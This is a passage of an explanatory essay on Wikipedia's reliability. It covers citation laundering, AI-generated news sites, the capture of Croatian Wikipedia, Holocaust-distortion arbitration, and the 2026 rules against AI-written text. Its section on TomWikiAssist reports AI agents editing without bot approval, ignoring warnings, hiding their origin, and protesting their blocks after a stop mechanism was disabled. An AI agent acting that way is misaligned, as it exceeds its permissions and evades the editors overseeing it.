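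He gave no source, and for a while nobody asked for one. A year later he found the name on hundreds of websites. In June 2010 the *Independent*, the *Daily Express* and *Metro* all used it in reports on exotic animals living wild in Britain. It later appeared in books from the university presses of Chicago and Cambridge. Someone eventually added a footnote to Wikipedia's article, citing one of the newspapers that had repeated the joke. The name stayed in the article until May 2014, when Eric Randall told the story in *The New Yorker*.

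The footnote made the article worse because citing a newspaper made the nickname look settled, when without a source it would have looked doubtful. An editor who removed it would also have had to explain what was wrong with the source. Better source ratings would hardly have helped, because the name appeared not only in the *Daily Mail* but also in a scholarly book from Cambridge, which almost any editor would accept.

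Wikipedia's verifiability policy forbids citing publications that rely on Wikipedia, but journalists seldom say where they found a nickname. A more reliable test is to use the edit history to find the day the name was added to the article, then search for earlier uses. Editors found none online for "Brazilian aardvark". This takes perhaps half an hour per claim, so editors will do it only when they are already suspicious.

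An invented nickname can become true if enough people use it, and by 2014 Breves was not far from being right that the animal is "also known as" the Brazilian aardvark. The same process is more serious when the invention is a date or an accusation, which repetition cannot make true. The websites that copied Seigenthaler's false biography were easy to recognise as copies, but a reporter who had rewritten one sentence of it would have produced what looked like independent confirmation.

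### News sites written by machines

Editors who ask where something was published also assume that running a publication takes some effort. A plausible news site used to need human writers, but with language models it no longer does. *Next*, a French technology news outlet, has spent years compiling a list of French-language news sites that rely on AI. By December 2025 it had identified 8,900 sites as wholly or partly AI-generated (Next, 2025), and by November 2026 the list had about 20,000. Nearly 40 percent of French people were visiting such sites by July 2026, according to *Les sites d'information générés par l'IA poursuivent leur progression* (2026), a press release from GESTE, an association of French online publishers. That figure covers visits to only 232 of the sites.

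Some Wikipedia editors cited these sites. *Sites d'infos générés par IA* (2026), published in LaLIST, a French research institute's news digest, reports that in November 2026 editors of the French edition found more than 30,000 references to 2,187 of the sites on *Next*'s list. Those sites made up more than a tenth of the list and were cited about 14 times each on average. These references at least lead to pages that exist, unlike the fabricated citations that language models also produce.

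The figure doesn't measure how many of the 30,000 statements are false. Some of the pages may be accurate rewrites of real journalism, and some references may be older than the AI text, since a website can change its owner or methods, as CNET did. But a reader who follows such a footnote can't tell whether anyone checked the claim. If the language model learned the claim from Wikipedia, then Wikipedia is indirectly citing itself, as it did with the Brazilian aardvark.

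Wikipedia's rules don't permit these citations. A site with no reputation for checking facts was never a reliable source, and the verifiability policy specifically warns against content farms. But editors have to recognise a content farm before they can exclude it. They knew the *Daily Mail* well and had argued about it for two years, but they could mistake an unfamiliar site with a sensible name and a tidy layout for a small regional newspaper.

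Editors also cannot discuss each site individually. *Next*'s list grew by about 1,000 sites a month between the two counts, though some of the growth must reflect better detection. In the seven years to May 2024, the English edition deprecated 52 sources, fewer than *Next* was adding every two days.

Wikimédia France, the association that supports Wikipedia in France, has therefore partnered with *Next*. Their plan, which Truong (2026) describes in *IA et faux médias*, includes a moderation tool so that editors can stop new references to these sites as well as remove old ones. In December 2026, volunteers are removing references to 31 of the sites, one site a day. At that rate, all 2,187 would take about six years, so the plan's success depends heavily on the tool and on how often *Next* mistakes a real newspaper for a fake one.

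## Croatian Wikipedia and the Holocaust in Poland: when the rules failed

A list of unreliable sources helps only if the people in charge of an encyclopedia want to use it. The Croatian Wikipedia has the same core policies as the English edition, but for about ten years a small group of its administrators promoted a far-right version of history and blocked editors who objected. No group has had that kind of control over the English edition, but in 2023 two historians accused a handful of its editors of distorting articles on the Holocaust in Poland.

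### How the group took control

Speakers of Croatian, Serbian and Bosnian can understand one another, and the region's first Wikipedia, which opened in January 2002, served all of them. By February 2003 each language also had its own edition.

*Governance Capture in a Self-Governing Community* (Kharazian, Starbird and Hill, 2023) reconstructs the Croatian takeover from interviews with 15 people, five of whom had edited Croatian Wikipedia. The site's founders became much less active between 2005 and 2007, and a second generation of administrators replaced them. The new administrators' leader was for a time almost the only active "bureaucrat", an editor who can appoint and remove administrators, so anyone who wanted to become an administrator had to get on with him and his friends.

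Another administrator then built what one interviewee called a "personality cult". He moved the group's discussions to private channels on services such as Discord and Telegram, where members settled their position before presenting it on the site as the general view. He also installed friendly administrators and two checkusers, who can see the network addresses behind accounts. Checkusers are supposed to catch sockpuppets, extra accounts that one person uses to pose as several. The group was using sockpuppets to rig administrator elections, and one of its checkusers eventually fabricated data, according to the same interviewee.

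*Croatian Wikipedia* (Smallbones, 2021) names Kubura as the leader of the captured edition. Another editor said he had an "army of socks", and investigators eventually linked him to about 80 accounts.

The group could then deal with its critics one at a time. An administrator blocked an editor for pointing out the far-right bias, citing a rule against hate speech. Another editor's additions on gay and lesbian subjects were repeatedly removed, supposedly for faults in language or style. "We have admins who behave like medieval lords," one editor told the researchers.

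The group did all this without repealing any core policy. On Wikipedia an edit has consensus until somebody disputes it, and people whom an administrator has blocked can't dispute anything. The edition did lack rules for its administrators. In June 2021 its page on administrators still gave no procedure for removing one, and the edition had no agreed policy on when they could block people.

### What the articles said

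The best-known example is the article on Jasenovac, a concentration camp run by the Ustaše. This fascist movement ruled Croatia as a Nazi puppet state from 1941 to 1945 and massacred hundreds of thousands of Serbs, Jews, Roma and political opponents. The English, German, French and Spanish Wikipedias called Jasenovac a concentration and extermination camp, but from 2017 to 2020 the Croatian edition called it a "collection and labor camp". It also gave historians' figures for the number of victims the same weight as much lower ones from known Holocaust deniers. This broke the rule of due weight, but the group decided which sources were reliable.

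Other articles played down the convictions of Croatians for war crimes in the 1990s. The Record's *Wikimedia bans admin of Wikipedia Croatia for pushing radical right agendas* lists more examples, including a claim that the European Union used propaganda to trick Croatians into joining. Editors also tried to add terms from right-wing theory, such as "de-Croatisation", to hundreds of articles.

A general test of quality might have missed most of this. In 2011 Kubelka and Šoštarić had experts compare 250 articles in the Croatian Wikipedia with their counterparts in the national encyclopedia. They found more than twice as many errors in Wikipedia, but judged 91 percent of its articles neutral, against 98 percent in the national encyclopedia. In the natural sciences, Wikipedia had fewer errors than the national encyclopedia. The capture was then at an early stage, but even later a nationalist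 group would have had little reason to edit articles on chemistry.

### Who could step in

Editors began complaining about Croatian Wikipedia in about 2007, and newspapers covered the complaints from 2010. In September 2013 Croatia's education minister advised students to use the English edition instead. Wales replied that the complaints were not new and that separating the Croatian and Serbian editions had been a mistake.

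Editors who couldn't get a hearing on the Croatian site opened at least three requests for comment on Meta, where volunteers from all the editions discuss common problems. But each edition writes its own rules and chooses its own administrators, and volunteers elsewhere were reluctant to override an edition whose language most of them couldn't read. The Wikimedia Foundation had the legal power to remove anybody, but its staff rarely intervene in an edition's internal affairs.

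Kubura was finally banned from all Wikimedia sites in November 2020, after a discussion on Meta. Several of his allies lost their powers the following March. The Foundation began planning an assessment during the discussion and published it in June 2021. Its author, an outside expert on disinformation and a native speaker of the language, stayed anonymous, presumably to avoid harassment.

The expert called the case "project capture", by analogy with private interests capturing a state, and concluded that the group had intentionally distorted articles from at least 2011 to 2020. When people objected, its members changed the subject, discredited them or bullied them. The expert partly blamed the decision to have separate national editions, which had sorted editors by political outlook and left the Croatian edition with too few editors who would disagree. He recommended that the Croatian editors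 rebuild their system of government with outside help, choose administrators jointly with the neighbouring editions, and explore merging with the original Serbo-Croatian edition.

He also found a weakness that went beyond Croatian Wikipedia. The requests on Meta had failed, and there was no adequate alternative. Jan Eissfeldt, the Foundation's head of trust and safety, admitted to Smallbones that the Foundation "did not adequately understand some of the unique risks". In the comments below the article, Smallbones gave all the credit for ending the affair to the volunteers, who had tried for ten years with little help from the Foundation. But he thought the assessment might help settle the next such case in three or four years.

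The Foundation moved faster over the Chinese edition. In September 2021 it announced that it was banning several administrators there after an internal investigation into "infiltration". Press reports accused them of promoting Beijing's views, interfering in elections and harassing other volunteers. The Foundation could therefore have acted on the Croatian edition years earlier. It had reason to be cautious, because if it removed administrators whenever someone alleged bias, it would soon be deciding what articles say. But rigged elections and invented technical evidence are misconduct, and the Foundation could have investigated them without ruling on the history of Jasenovac.

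### Why the Serbian edition escaped

The separation of the languages can't be the whole explanation, because the Serbian and Bosnian editions separated too and no single group took over either of them. Kharazian and colleagues therefore compared the Croatian edition with its neighbours, particularly the Serbian one. Between April and October 2022, they interviewed the five Croatian editors, four editors from the Serbian edition, one from the English edition and five people who worked across many editions. They coded the transcripts line by line, grouped the codes into themes, and identified three conditions that together make capture likely.

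| Edition | Articles | Active editors a month | Devices reading it a month | Value as a target | Leadership and rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Croatian | 213,000 | 181 | 4 million | High | Closed, informal |
| Serbian | 662,000 | 318 | 4 million | High | Open, formal |
| Serbo-Croatian | 457,000 | 40 | 2 million | Low | Not assessed in detail |
| Bosnian | 90,000 | 44 | 1 million | Low | Not assessed in detail |

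People only try to capture an edition if it is worth the effort. The Croatian and Serbian editions had large audiences and could be used to tell a national story. Hardly anyone looks for an encyclopedia in "Serbo-Croatian", and one editor described that edition as a place for "outcasts" from the other three.

A closed leadership makes capture easier. One of the Serbian edition's founders recalled making people administrators after a month of editing and bureaucrats after two. This spread power among people who disagreed with one another. Another editor estimated that the edition was split about 50-50 between liberals and right-wingers. Shi, Teplitskiy and colleagues found that this kind of mixture produced better articles on the English Wikipedia.

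The remaining condition is informal government. The Serbian edition, by contrast, had written rules for blocking people and removing administrators. Only established, recently active accounts could vote for administrators, which made sockpuppets less useful. Serbian volunteers had also set up a legal association, Wikimedia Serbia. Such associations don't usually interfere with articles, but they bring in new people and make a takeover harder to hide.

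On this account, a valuable edition is at the highest risk if it is closed and informal, and at low risk if it is open and formal. Kharazian and colleagues put valuable editions that are closed but formal, or open but informal, at medium risk. This is a reasonable guess, but they compared one edition that was both closed and informal with one that was neither, so they couldn't tell which condition matters more.

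The capture may also have partly caused the lack of rules. A group that controls an edition has no reason to write a procedure for its own removal, and the page on administrators that the researchers examined dates from the end of the group's rule. The history of early openness relies heavily on a founder of the Serbian edition, who has reason to remember it fondly. Neither of the two former Croatian administrators the researchers approached replied. The Serbian edition also had many more editors, partly because more people speak Serbian, so its size may explain some of its resilience.

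An edition can avoid capture and still be biased. An early Serbian Wikipedia article on Srebrenica, where the Bosnian Serb army massacred Bosniaks in 1995, played down the killings, but editors could dispute it. Volunteers have reported problems similar to Croatian Wikipedia's on the Azerbaijani, Japanese, Chechen and Hindi editions, so the three conditions could be tested there.

### The Holocaust in Poland, in English

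The English edition meets only one of the conditions for capture, its value as a target. It has hundreds of administrators and rules for nearly everything. Nevertheless, Grabowski and Klein argued in *Wikipedia's Intentional Distortion of the History of the Holocaust* (2023) that a few committed editors had skewed its account of the Holocaust in Poland towards the one favoured by right-wing Polish nationalists.

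Jan Grabowski and Shira Klein, historians in Ottawa and California, examined 25 articles and nearly 300 talk pages, noticeboards and other working pages, and interviewed editors. They found that the articles exaggerated how many Poles had rescued Jews, played down Polish antisemitism and collaboration, inflated Jewish collaboration with the Nazis, and linked Jews with communism. They listed 11 accounts, six of them still active, including Piotrus, Volunteer Marek and GizzyCatBella. These accounts had written 67 percent of the long article on the history of the Jews in Poland.

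In one of their examples, the article on Polish rescuers said in May 2022 that the Germans had massacred 150 people in the Polish village of Białka and one other village "for sheltering Jews". According to Grabowski and Klein, the Germans executed 96 men in Białka in reprisal, believing that the villagers had helped communist and left-wing partisans. Some of the partisans were Jewish. The article's source, *Martyrs of Charity*, was a devotional book with no academic standards.

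Wikipedia's separate article on Białka had also said that the villagers died for helping Jews, and cited a Polish book published in 1981. The cited pages mention a Jewish unit among the partisans but say the villagers were killed for helping the partisans, which is the reason the Polish Wikipedia correctly gave.

This kind of error is hard for an ordinary editor to catch because the village and the massacre are real. The first footnote cites a book that agrees with the article, and checking the second requires reading Polish. But changing the motive turns a reprisal against supporters of the partisans into evidence that whole villages sheltered Jews.

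Some other errors were cruder. For fifteen years an article said that the Germans had killed 200,000 people in a camp in Warsaw, using gas chambers in a railway tunnel. For almost three years another showed a photograph of a Yiddish notice about Soviet-run elections, under a Soviet emblem, with a caption calling it a Jewish banner welcoming the Soviet invaders. The article on Poles honoured for rescuing Jews said that many Poles had hidden "hundreds of thousands" of them. Grabowski and Klein call this absurd, since no more than 30,000 Polish Jews survived the war on Polish territory. More Jews hid than survived, because many were caught, but the book cited for the claim was no better evidence of how many hid. The article on rescuers had "good article" status, like the one on the imaginary Bicholim conflict.

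### Source by source

Grabowski and Klein's most revealing case concerns the historian Richard Lukas and his book *The Forgotten Holocaust* (1986). In a 13-page review, David Engel, a leading scholar of the subject, accused Lukas of distortion and inaccuracy. Piotrus, who wrote 92 percent of Wikipedia's article on the book, quoted its favourable reviews at length. In the article on Lukas, he summed up the book's reception as a number of positive reviews and "a single dissenting critical review". Grabowski and Klein say that most of the favourable reviews were only a page or two long, and that their writers had far less expertise than Engel. When the editor François Robere removed one of the favourable reviews, Piotrus restored it within five hours.

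An outsider who came to settle that dispute would have seen several reviews on one side and one on the other. Under the due weight policy, the expert's view should count for more, but the outsider would have to know which reviewer was the expert. Once Lukas appears respectable in his biography, editors can also cite him more easily in other articles.

Piotrus and Volunteer Marek denied distorting history for a nationalist cause. They accused Grabowski and Klein of selecting and misreading the evidence, and of adopting the version of events given by Icewhiz, an opponent whom the Arbitration Committee had banned in 2019 for harassing other editors. The ban is relevant to Icewhiz's claims about people, but it doesn't change the wording of a Yiddish poster. Icewhiz corrected the caption and helped to remove the false account of the Warsaw camp.

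The editors have a better case on intention. Grabowski and Klein chose their 25 articles, so they can't show how common such errors were, and their footnotes trace some of the claims to other people. An unregistered user added the line about thousands of Poles executed for saving Jews, and an editor who isn't on their list first cited Lukas to support a similar claim. The editors' share of the text also doesn't measure their share of the mistakes. There is strong evidence that the articles were wrong and good evidence that certain editors repeatedly defended weak sources, but it is harder to establish that 11 accounts shared a deliberate plan. The researcher Nathan TeBlunthuis nevertheless wrote in The Signpost that showing the distortion was an important contribution.

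### The arbitration case of 2023

The essay appeared on 9 February 2023, and the Arbitration Committee opened a case in response. The case covered the conduct of named editors in this area, as The Signpost reported. The arbitrators took evidence in two phases so that they could ask questions in between. They closed the case on 20 May and listed the remedies on Wikipedia's *Arbitration Committee/Noticeboard*.

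| Editor | Remedy |
|---|---|
| Volunteer Marek | Topic ban; one revert per page; no interaction with two opponents |
| My very best wishes | Topic ban; no interaction with Piotrus or Volunteer Marek, after disruptive attempts to defend them |
| François Robere | Topic ban; no interaction with Volunteer Marek |
| Piotrus | A reminder that he had used private communication disruptively in the past |

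The topic bans cover the Second World War in Poland and the history of Jews in Poland, and editors can appeal after a year. According to The Forward's *Wikipedia disciplines editors in Holocaust distortion dispute*, most arbitrators opposed banning Volunteer Marek from the whole site, despite finding repeated violations. François Robere had been trying to correct the distortions, but was uncivil.

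During the case the committee also blocked GizzyCatBella as a sockpuppet of Jacurek, an editor whom administrators had blocked indefinitely in 2011. Both names were on Grabowski and Klein's list, so at least two of the 11 accounts belonged to one person. The 2011 block had failed to keep that person out, and Wikipedia's checkusers cannot see who is using an account.

The committee also tightened an earlier rule on sources. If an editor removes a source from an article in this area, nobody may restore it without agreement on the talk page or the reliable sources noticeboard. The rule exempts peer-reviewed articles, academic books from reputable publishers and articles from reputable institutions. At least for weak sources, it reverses the usual advantage of the editor who adds a source first.

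The rule would have given editors clear grounds to exclude *Martyrs of Charity*, which a religious foundation published, but not *The Forgotten Holocaust*, which the University Press of Kentucky published. It also doesn't settle whether Poland's Institute of National Remembrance is a "reputable institution". Grabowski and Klein write that this state body turned to defending Poland's reputation, and that most of its noteworthy specialists on Polish–Jewish relations resigned or lost their jobs. An editor can also follow the rule and still summarize a good source falsely. One article cited three scholarly works for a claim that Jewish militiamen in the town of Stawiski had deported Polish families, but the claim appears in none of them.

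### What the arbitrators left open

The arbitrators said they were not deciding the historical facts, or whether Grabowski and Klein had reported them correctly. Klein criticised this refusal to deal with content, as Bri (2023) notes in *Final decision in "World War II and the history of Jews in Poland"*. The arbitrators could remove Volunteer Marek from the discussion of Białka, but their decision could not settle why 96 men died there, or whether Engel was right or Lukas's admirers were. Someone still had to read the books and rewrite the articles, and François Robere, who had been willing to try, was now barred from doing so.

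The arbitrators were no more qualified to rule on the history of wartime Poland than on homeopathy. But Wikipedia could have asked historians to review the disputed passages and publish their reasons, and left editors to decide what to change. The review would give editors a source to discuss without requiring anyone to rule on the history. It would work only if the editors could agree on the reviewers, which would not be easy in this field.

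The committee asked the Foundation only for a white paper on how researchers should write about Wikipedians and their personal information. The request was reasonable, since several of the editors had real names and jobs to protect, but it did not help readers learn what happened in Białka.

### Control and persistence

The Croatian group needed the power to silence other editors because its distortions were easy to see. Anyone who could read the English or German article on Jasenovac would notice what was missing from the Croatian one. On the English edition, persistent editors could shape an article on wartime Poland without blocking anyone. They needed patience, books that looked respectable, and few opponents with the knowledge and time to check them. An article on a village massacre may have only one or two editors able to do so.

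Removing people was therefore a better remedy on Croatian Wikipedia than on the English edition. Once the Croatian group had lost its powers, other editors could correct the articles by the ordinary methods, and scholars and other Wikipedias had already identified the errors. Editors of the English edition could always use those methods, but their disputes lacked expertise. Blocking a few more accounts there doesn't supply it, though it may make the work pleasant enough for experts to stay.

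The written rules also failed in different ways. The Croatian edition had policies on content but almost none that limited its administrators. The English edition had both kinds, but its editors could exploit the gap between them, because citing a weak book politely is not misconduct. The newer Universal Code of Conduct sets minimum standards of behaviour for every edition. Outsiders can now judge administrators like Kubura against a common standard, but only on their conduct.

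### Since then

After the bans, alienated editors began returning to the Croatian edition and rewriting its articles. One said he could now work on an article about minority languages, which would have been "impossible" before. By July 2022 the edition had basic rules for administrators, but its blocking policy was still a proposal that October. From 2020 to early 2022, more than 200 people made at least five edits each month. By July 2024 the number had dropped to about 135, slightly fewer than in 2014, when the old group was in charge. The editions have not merged. In 2021 the Foundation's expert warned that the banned administrators might return under new names.

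On the English edition, editors under topic bans could appeal from May 2024, while the rule on sources has no expiry date. Six months after the ruling, Klein (2023), in *Exposing the Holocaust Lies on the Dark Side of Wikipedia*, listed the edition's defences, from thousands of active editors up to the Foundation's staff of 700, and concluded that the system was much weaker than people would like.

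## AI-written text on Wikipedia, 2023 to 2026

Articles on wartime Poland in the English edition contained false statements with real footnotes, and it took persistent editors to keep them there. Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, anyone has been able to produce text with the same fault in seconds, usually without meaning harm.

In December 2023 several editors talking on Wikipedia's Discord server noticed that some odd new articles shared the same turns of phrase. They founded WikiProject AI Cleanup, whose volunteers look for machine-written text and repair or remove it. One founder, Ellia Lebleu, a doctoral student in AI, described the work to the magazine IEEE Spectrum in October 2026. Le Fil IA's *Comment les éditeurs de Wikipédia font en sorte que l'encyclopédie reste rédigée* (2026) summarises the interview. (AI agents wrote that summary, and the site published it before any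 human had read it.)

The first signs of AI-written text were easy to spot. ChatGPT's articles used phrases like "stands as a testament" and "rich cultural heritage", and ended with a conclusion, which encyclopedia articles don't have. By 2025 the signs had become structural, such as grouping everything in threes or denying one thing in order to assert another. People write like this too, so one instance proves nothing, but a page full of them is suspicious. Volunteers also look at behaviour, since someone who posts five articles of several thousand words in five minutes has not written them by hand.

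The project publishes its list of signs as advice, not policy. Anybody who wants to disguise machine-written text can read the list, and newer models produce different patterns, so it needs constant revision. The list also describes only style, so somebody still has to check the sources to find out whether the text is true.

### Real sources that don't support the text

Editors worried at first about citations to works that don't exist. These are fairly easy to catch, because a search for the title finds nothing. An editor exposed the imaginary Bicholim conflict that way in 2012.

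According to 林 (2026), in *維基百科志工清理AI文章，偵測後仍要逐項查來源*, an AI-written passage in the article on the beetle *Estola albosignata* cited real but irrelevant German and French sources. The French one was about another species. An English-speaking patroller could have confirmed that both sources existed without noticing the problem.

Wiki Education, which trains students and academics to edit Wikipedia, ran 3,078 new articles from its programs since 2022 through Pangram's AI-text detector. The detector flagged 178, none of them from before ChatGPT's release. About half the staff then spent a month of summer 2025 checking the flagged articles. Only 7 percent, or about a dozen, had fake sources, but more than two-thirds failed verification, meaning that they cited real, relevant sources for information that wasn't in them. In most of the flagged articles, nearly every cited sentence failed verification.

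Wiki Education reported no such figure for the articles Pangram hadn't flagged. Students misread sources even when they don't use a chatbot, and the staff knew they were checking suspicious articles, so the study can't show exactly how much worse the machine-written ones were. Still, it is hard to believe that students who had read their sources would get nearly every sentence wrong.

These articles date from 2025 or earlier. Language models have improved a great deal since, but the fault apparently persists. Wiki Education's *Wikipedia in the age of generative AI* (2026) describes a September 2026 panel where Sage Ross, the organization's chief technology officer, said that current models can produce accurate facts and suggest relevant sources, but that linking a particular claim to a particular source "is where AI usually completely breaks down". Oliver Wunsch, an art historian on the panel,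 had found at least one claim that failed verification in every flagged text from his courses. His experience is weaker evidence than the staff's review because he was looking for a failure each time.

A true statement with the wrong footnote is a serious fault on Wikipedia, because the content policies base trust on the source rather than the writer. A reader who checks the footnote and doesn't find the claim there can't tell whether the claim is true.

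Checking also takes far longer than writing. Suppose a chatbot writes an article with 30 cited sentences in one minute, and an editor needs five minutes to find each source and read the relevant page. Checking the article will take two and a half hours, or longer if some of the sources are books. Wikipedia's essay on large language models describes an informal "social contract" under which editors put effort into their contributions so that others needn't clean up after them. Before chatbots, a long, fluent article with footnotes was decent evidence that its writer had kept to this contract, but now it is very weak evidence.

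### How much there is

*The Rise of AI-Generated Content in Wikipedia* (Brooks, Eggert and Peskoff, 2024) gave the first estimate. The researchers used two detectors, GPTZero and Binoculars, each set to flag only 1 percent of articles from before the chatbot era, which people must have written. The detectors flagged over 5 percent of newly created English articles. Up to one percentage point of that could be false alarms, but the detectors also missed some machine-written text, so the researchers treat the result as a lower bound.

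In Wiki Education's review, Pangram flagged a similar share of articles, 178 of the 3,078 it checked, or about 6 percent. The share rose from term to term after ChatGPT's release, so it must have been higher than 6 percent by 2025. For comparison, *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) puts the share of webpages containing AI-generated text at nearly 25 percent in August 2026, after correcting for detectors' errors.

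Both figures cover only new articles, so they don't show how much of what people read on Wikipedia is machine-written. Wiki Education's figure is also limited to its own programs, whose students may use chatbots more or less than other newcomers do. Both figures depend on the detectors being right.

Some independent evidence supports Pangram's accuracy. Researchers from Princeton, the University of Mississippi and Wiki Education gave Pangram student edits from 2015 up to ChatGPT's release, without their dates, and it classified all of them as human. It raised false alarms on bibliographies and outlines until Wiki Education began to strip out everything except plain prose. Even a false-alarm rate of 1 percent would explain only about 30 of the 178 flagged articles.

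For an individual editor, false alarms matter much more. Wikipedia's *WikiProject AI Cleanup/Guide* cites research showing that heavy users of language models can tell whether AI generated an article about 90 percent of the time. It warns that an expert who tags ten pages has probably accused one person falsely. The warning is sensible, but as with ClueBot NG's reverts, the share of flags that are wrong also depends on how common the problem is. The rates in this table are assumptions.

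| Hypothetical batch of 1,000 new pages | AI pages flagged | Human pages flagged | Share of flags that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 by AI; a person judges, and is right about 90% of both kinds | 180 | 80 | 31% |
| 200 by AI; a detector catches 95% and wrongly flags 1% of human pages | 190 | 8 | 4% |
| 20 by AI; the same detector | 19 | 10 | 34% |

The expert in the first row is wrong about nearly one accusation in three. The detector does much better on the same pages, but not on the third batch, where few people have used AI. A flag is therefore better evidence of AI use on a newcomer's draft than on the work of an editor with a long and careful record.

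### From quick deletion to a ban

Editors of the English Wikipedia tightened the rules in three steps. In the summer of 2025 they allowed administrators to delete some AI-written pages on sight, without the usual discussion of about a week. *How Wikipedia is fighting AI slop content* quotes one supporter as saying that reviewers were "flooded non-stop with horrendous drafts".

The rule applies to pages that nobody can have reviewed properly before posting. The evidence might be a chatbot's reply to its user left in the text, stray chatbot markup, or citations that are impossible or make no sense. An administrator has to rule out innocent explanations, such as a typing error or a dead link. One faulty citation is not enough, nor is a detector's score, however high. The page's creator can object on the talk page and, after deletion, ask for a review.

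These safeguards are reasonable, but they limit the rule to catching careless editors. Most of the flagged articles at Wiki Education had real, relevant sources, so the rule would probably not have removed them. When Wiki Education's staff proposed deleting some of the worst through a slower process, other editors objected and kept several.

The second step was a short guideline against using language models to generate new articles "from scratch", adopted on 24 November 2025 according to Willison (2025). *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content* (Adair, 2026) reports that many editors regarded it as a placeholder. It did not cover pasting machine-written paragraphs into an existing article. Chaotic Enby, an administrator, told Tech Newsday that earlier proposals had failed because editors agreed that change was needed but found each text too vague or too rigid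 (*Wikipedia bans AI-generated content in articles, allows limited editing use*, 2026).

On 20 March 2026 editors replaced the placeholder by 44 votes to 2. Wikipedia's guideline on writing articles with large language models now prohibits using them "to generate or rewrite article content", in new and existing articles alike. It allows two exceptions:

1. Editors may ask a model to suggest refinements to their own writing and adopt some of them after checking, as long as the model adds no content of its own.
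2. Editors may use a model to translate an article from another language's Wikipedia, under separate guidance.

Within days, editors had narrowed "refinements" to "basic copyedits", the wording quoted in Boing Boing's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated content* (2026). The guideline's reason for caution is that a model asked to polish a sentence may change its meaning, so that the cited source no longer supports it. Under the guideline, nobody should face sanctions for style alone, because some people naturally write like chatbots. Editors should look at whether the text follows the content policies and at the person's other recent edits.

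The guideline covers article text, so people can still use AI to look for sources or gaps. Other rules already barred AI-generated images and machine-written comments on talk pages.

Since 24 September 2026, the editing software has also warned people who paste in text from ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Copilot or DeepSeek. It detects hidden information copied from the chatbot's page and prompts anyone who keeps the text to give a reason. No warning appears if someone retypes the text or pastes it without that information. Like the prompt for missing footnotes, the warning helps people who don't know the rule.

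### For and against the ban

The ban is hard to reconcile with the principle that Wikipedia judges an edit by its sources, not by who made it. Florence Devouard used that principle in 2007 to argue against checking editors' degrees. If a machine-written paragraph is accurate and every footnote supports it, deleting it makes the article worse. Wiki Education began its own review with the similar view that AI text wasn't necessarily a problem if it was accurate. The ban also burdens people who admit to using AI more than people who conceal it, because nobody can identify AI text with certainty.

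Supporters of the ban mostly pointed to the work that AI-written text made for them. Chatbot text often breaks the core content policies, and by early 2026 editors were bringing more and more complaints about it to administrators, according to 404 Media's *Wikipedia Bans AI-Generated Content*. Under the old rules, a volunteer who suspected that a chatbot had written a long article had to refute it sentence by sentence. The ban lets the volunteer remove the text and leaves its contributor to rewrite it from the sources.

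The ban's supporters have the better case, at least while so much AI-written text fails verification. An editor who checks every sentence of a chatbot's draft against its source has already done most of the work of writing the article, so the ban adds little work for careful editors and saves everyone else a great deal. If models came to cite sources more accurately than the average newcomer, the ban would be much harder to defend, and editors could change it by consensus like any other guideline.

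Wiki Education's results suggest that telling people the rules works. In autumn 2025 it taught 6,357 new editors not to paste in chatbot text, and emailed those whose writing Pangram flagged, often while they were still doing practice exercises. Only 5 percent had AI text flagged in a live article, while staff had expected about 25 percent based on the earlier trend. There was no control group, and that forecast may have been too high. Most of these editors were also students with an instructor and a grade to think about, unlike ordinary newcomers.

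Translation remains a weak point. 404 Media's *AI Translations Are Adding Hallucinations to Wikipedia Articles* describes a group called OKA, which paid contractors, mostly in poorer countries, to translate articles with chatbots. Some of the translations contained errors that weren't in the original. One set of OKA's instructions told contractors to check the chatbot's output before changing any content. But a translator who only checks the English against the original will miss a footnote that was already wrong.

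### TomWikiAssist

In all these cases a person submitted the text. In the first week of March 2026, an account called TomWikiAssist began editing articles on AI safety and forecasting, and created several new ones. One was on Long Bets, a site where people wager on predictions. The Wikipedian's *TomWikiAssist* calls it a competent summary that might have passed a casual review. Patrollers recognised the style and flagged it on 6 March.

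The account then posted that it was operated by an AI agent, a program in which a language model carries out a series of actions by itself. This one ran on Anthropic's Claude. One editor stopped the agent by posting a string of characters designed to trigger a safety feature in Claude. Another editor blocked the account because, according to Gizmodo's *AI Agent Runs the 'I'm Being Censored' Playbook After Getting Banned*, it had been running bot scripts without approval.

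A blocked account can usually still edit its own talk page. When the blocking editor asked the agent there what it had been for, it gave a long answer naming its supposed operator. The stopping string no longer worked, apparently because the operator had changed the code. The agent then posted a complaint citing Wikipedia's policies on civility, harassment and personal attacks, and administrators blocked it from the talk page too. Posts about the affair appeared on its blog, including one conceding that the block was fair. Gizmodo reports that the operator said he might have suggested the posts, so they aren't good evidence of what an agent does unprompted. He thought the ban was an overreaction and, in an interview with Nieman Lab summarised in Beutler Ink's *Wikipedia's Zero Tolerance AI Policy*, accused the editors of burying their heads in the sand.

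Wikipedia already required anyone who wanted to run a bot to apply first, say what it would do and usually run a trial, as ClueBot NG's programmers did in 2010. This process lets editors inspect the bot's task and hold a known account responsible for it. TomWikiAssist's operator skipped the process, so the block was easy to justify even before the March guideline.

Finding the next agent will be harder. Patrollers notice traditional bots because they edit very fast or very often, but this agent worked at a human pace. Some editors wondered whether it was a person playing a joke, and they could not check, just as they could not check that Essjay was a professor. Patrollers caught it because its prose was recognisably machine-written, and it confirmed their suspicion. On 19 March they reported another suspected agent, HermeneuticMind, which ignored warnings and connected through home internet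 addresses that hid its origin. In October 2026 the Wikimedia Foundation said that OpenAI agents had made unauthorised edits to its sites (Muncaster, 2026, *Wikimedia Says Rogue AI Agents Abused its Platforms*). Nobody knows how many other agents have gone unnoticed because they write well and do not disclose what they are.

### Other editions

The German edition acted a month before the English one. In February 2026, almost two-thirds of voters approved a ban on articles generated with language models, according to heise online's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated articles, AI may only assist*. The exceptions are similar to the English ones and cover machine translation, error detection and research. The margin was much narrower than the English edition's 44 to 2, though that may partly reflect who voted.

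The Chinese edition had made less progress by October 2026. Its AI cleanup project, begun on 29 September, was still a placeholder, and a related project was being planned.

Some editions have relied on automatic writing for years. *Machines in the Margins* (Reeves and Simperl, 2025) reports that programs generated more than half the articles in the Vietnamese and Serbo-Croatian editions, and that a single user generated over a million in Egyptian Arabic. Wikipedia's first bot wrote articles from US census results. Such a program typically puts figures from a database into fixed sentences, so its articles are dull, but anyone can trace a town's population back to a row in the census. A fault in the program appears in every article it affects, so somebody can correct them all at once. A language model's errors follow no such pattern, so editors have to find them one by one, which is hardest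 for editions with few active editors.

### AI as a checker

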